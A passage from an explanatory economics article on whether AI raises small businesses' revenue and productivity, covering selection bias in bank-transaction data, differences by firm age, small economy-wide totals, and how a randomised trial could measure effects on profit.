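| Average growth | 8% | 4% |

The regular users grow 4 percentage points faster, which is $48,000 on revenue of $1.2 million. A strong link between growth and renewal could therefore produce the Institute's whole result. The low price of AI is another reason for caution. Most of Chase's small-business customers that paid for AI spent no more than $50 on it in July (Chase, 2026). At that rate, a firm would pay $600 a year, and a gain of $16,000 would be about 27 times what it spent on a service that its competitors can also buy.

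Payment records also miss free tools. Chase notes that more small businesses report using AI than pay for it. If some businesses in the Institute's comparison group cancelled a subscription and moved to a free chatbot, the measured gap would understate the effect of using AI.

The results differ by firm age. Among firms up to three years old, regular users had 6.1% higher revenue than the comparison group in months 13 to 18. Among firms aged four to seven, the difference was 7.3%. Firms aged eight or more had no statistically significant gain at any point in the 18 months. Chi Mac, one of the report's researchers, told Lichtenberg that older firms may have established processes that make AI harder to integrate, but that this can't be tested with the data. McElheran and colleagues found a similar difference in manufacturing, where the losses from AI were concentrated in older plants.

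Selection could also produce this pattern. Young firms' revenues tend to vary more, so the gap between those that renew and those that cancel would be larger even if AI had no effect. Young firms are also more likely to have used AI from the start. *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (Wheat, Mac and Passalacqua, 2026), an earlier report in the series, tracked adoption through the same bank's transactions. Lichtenberg cites its finding that 6.5% of businesses founded in 2025 paid for AI in their first month, compared with 1.2% of those founded in 2019. New firms can plan their work around AI without having to change existing practices, as older firms must.

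### Large gains for some firms and small totals

In the economy as a whole, AI's effect on productivity growth appears small so far, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve Board economists of the evidence up to about June 2026. They found that the recent pickup in US productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI, but they expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

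Some firms can gain a lot from AI even if the total gain across the economy is small, because the total depends on how much of the economy those firms represent. The figures in this example are invented.

| Firms | Share of output | Gain in productivity | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Light users | 60% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Non-users | 38% | 0 | 0 |
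| All firms | 100% | | 0.7% |

Over three years, 0.7% is less than a quarter of a percentage point a year, which ordinary changes in productivity growth would easily hide.

Carollo and colleagues found that most firms either don't use AI or don't use it very intensively. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used a national survey of US workers and found that they use generative AI across many occupations and tasks, but that within most tasks fewer than half of workers use it. In Denmark, the entire fall in employment came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Bonin and colleagues found that these firms employ too few people to move the national figure.

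The same arithmetic applies to the JPMorganChase result. Lichtenberg reports that 17.7% of small businesses were paying for AI by the end of 2025. Even if AI raised revenue by 4% at all of them, total small-business revenue would rise by only about 0.7%, assuming businesses that pay for AI are similar in size to those that don't.

Sales that one firm wins from another do not increase total sales across firms. Nor is a firm more productive if its costs rise as fast as its sales, and costs rose nearly that fast at the small businesses that kept paying for AI. Other gains never reach a firm's sales. At the software firms Chen and Stratton studied, for example, slower reviews held up the extra code.

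### A trial that could measure profit

A trial of AI's effect on profit would have to randomise firms, not consumers or workers, and collect their full accounts. An AI supplier, a bank or an online platform could invite firms to apply for a set of tools, then draw lots to decide which get access now and which get it three years later. Every applicant would eventually get the tools, which would make it easier to recruit firms and to persuade the later group to share its accounts.

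Researchers would compare all the firms offered early access with all those told to wait, including firms that never used the tools, abandoned them or went out of business. Dropping any of these firms would bring back selection bias. The Wald ratio would give the effect on compliers, the firms that used AI because of the offer. Many firms already use some AI, so the later group would probably buy other tools while it waited. The trial would therefore need usage records for both groups, and it would measure the effect of using more AI compared with less.

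A platform could more easily give firms the tools in random order over 18 months than over three years. But the comparison would end when the last group got access, perhaps while the early firms were still paying for training and reorganisation. Researchers could then mistake the early dip of a J-curve for a permanent loss.

To calculate profit, researchers would need costs that most existing studies leave out.

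| Cost | How to record it |
|---|---|
| AI fees | At the market price, even if the trial provides the tools free |
| Staff time for set-up, training and checking the AI's work | Hours multiplied by pay, including the owner's hours |
| Consultants, software and data | In full, with any capitalised amount listed separately |
| Advertising, stock and delivery for additional sales | The amount actually spent |
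| Abandoned AI projects | All spending up to the date the firm stopped |

Researchers would also need each firm's assets and debts at the start and in every later year. They could then calculate return on assets using profit before interest. If they recorded capitalised spending separately, they could also recalculate profit as if every firm had expensed that spending.

To measure how much of adopters' gain comes from their rivals, researchers could randomise both which firms get access to AI and the share that get it in each local market or product category, for example a quarter in some and three-quarters in others. If firms without access earn less where more of their rivals have it, part of the adopters' advantage comes at their rivals' expense. Randomising only which firms get access would not reveal how large that part is. The average effect could also hide differences between firms.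 Barwick and colleagues cite research in which an AI business assistant helped high-performing entrepreneurs but hurt low-performing ones, because the two groups acted on different parts of similar advice.

The trial would have to be large. If ROA has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, researchers need about 1,570 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect, even if every firm offered the tools uses them and no other firm does. If the offer raises AI use by only 50 percentage points, they need four times as many, about 6,300 per group. Controlling for pre-trial ROA would roughly halve these numbers if its correlation with later ROA is 0.7.

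A large online platform has enough sellers for a randomised trial of AI adoption. A platform like the one Barwick and colleagues studied already records sellers' sales and AI use, but it would still have to collect their costs. Too few listed firms are willing to leave the decision to adopt AI to chance, but one large company could randomise among its own branches. A retailer, for example, could introduce an AI ordering system in randomly chosen shops and compare their profits with those of the other shops. It would then have to subtract the head-office cost of building and running the system, which individual shops' accounts may not include.
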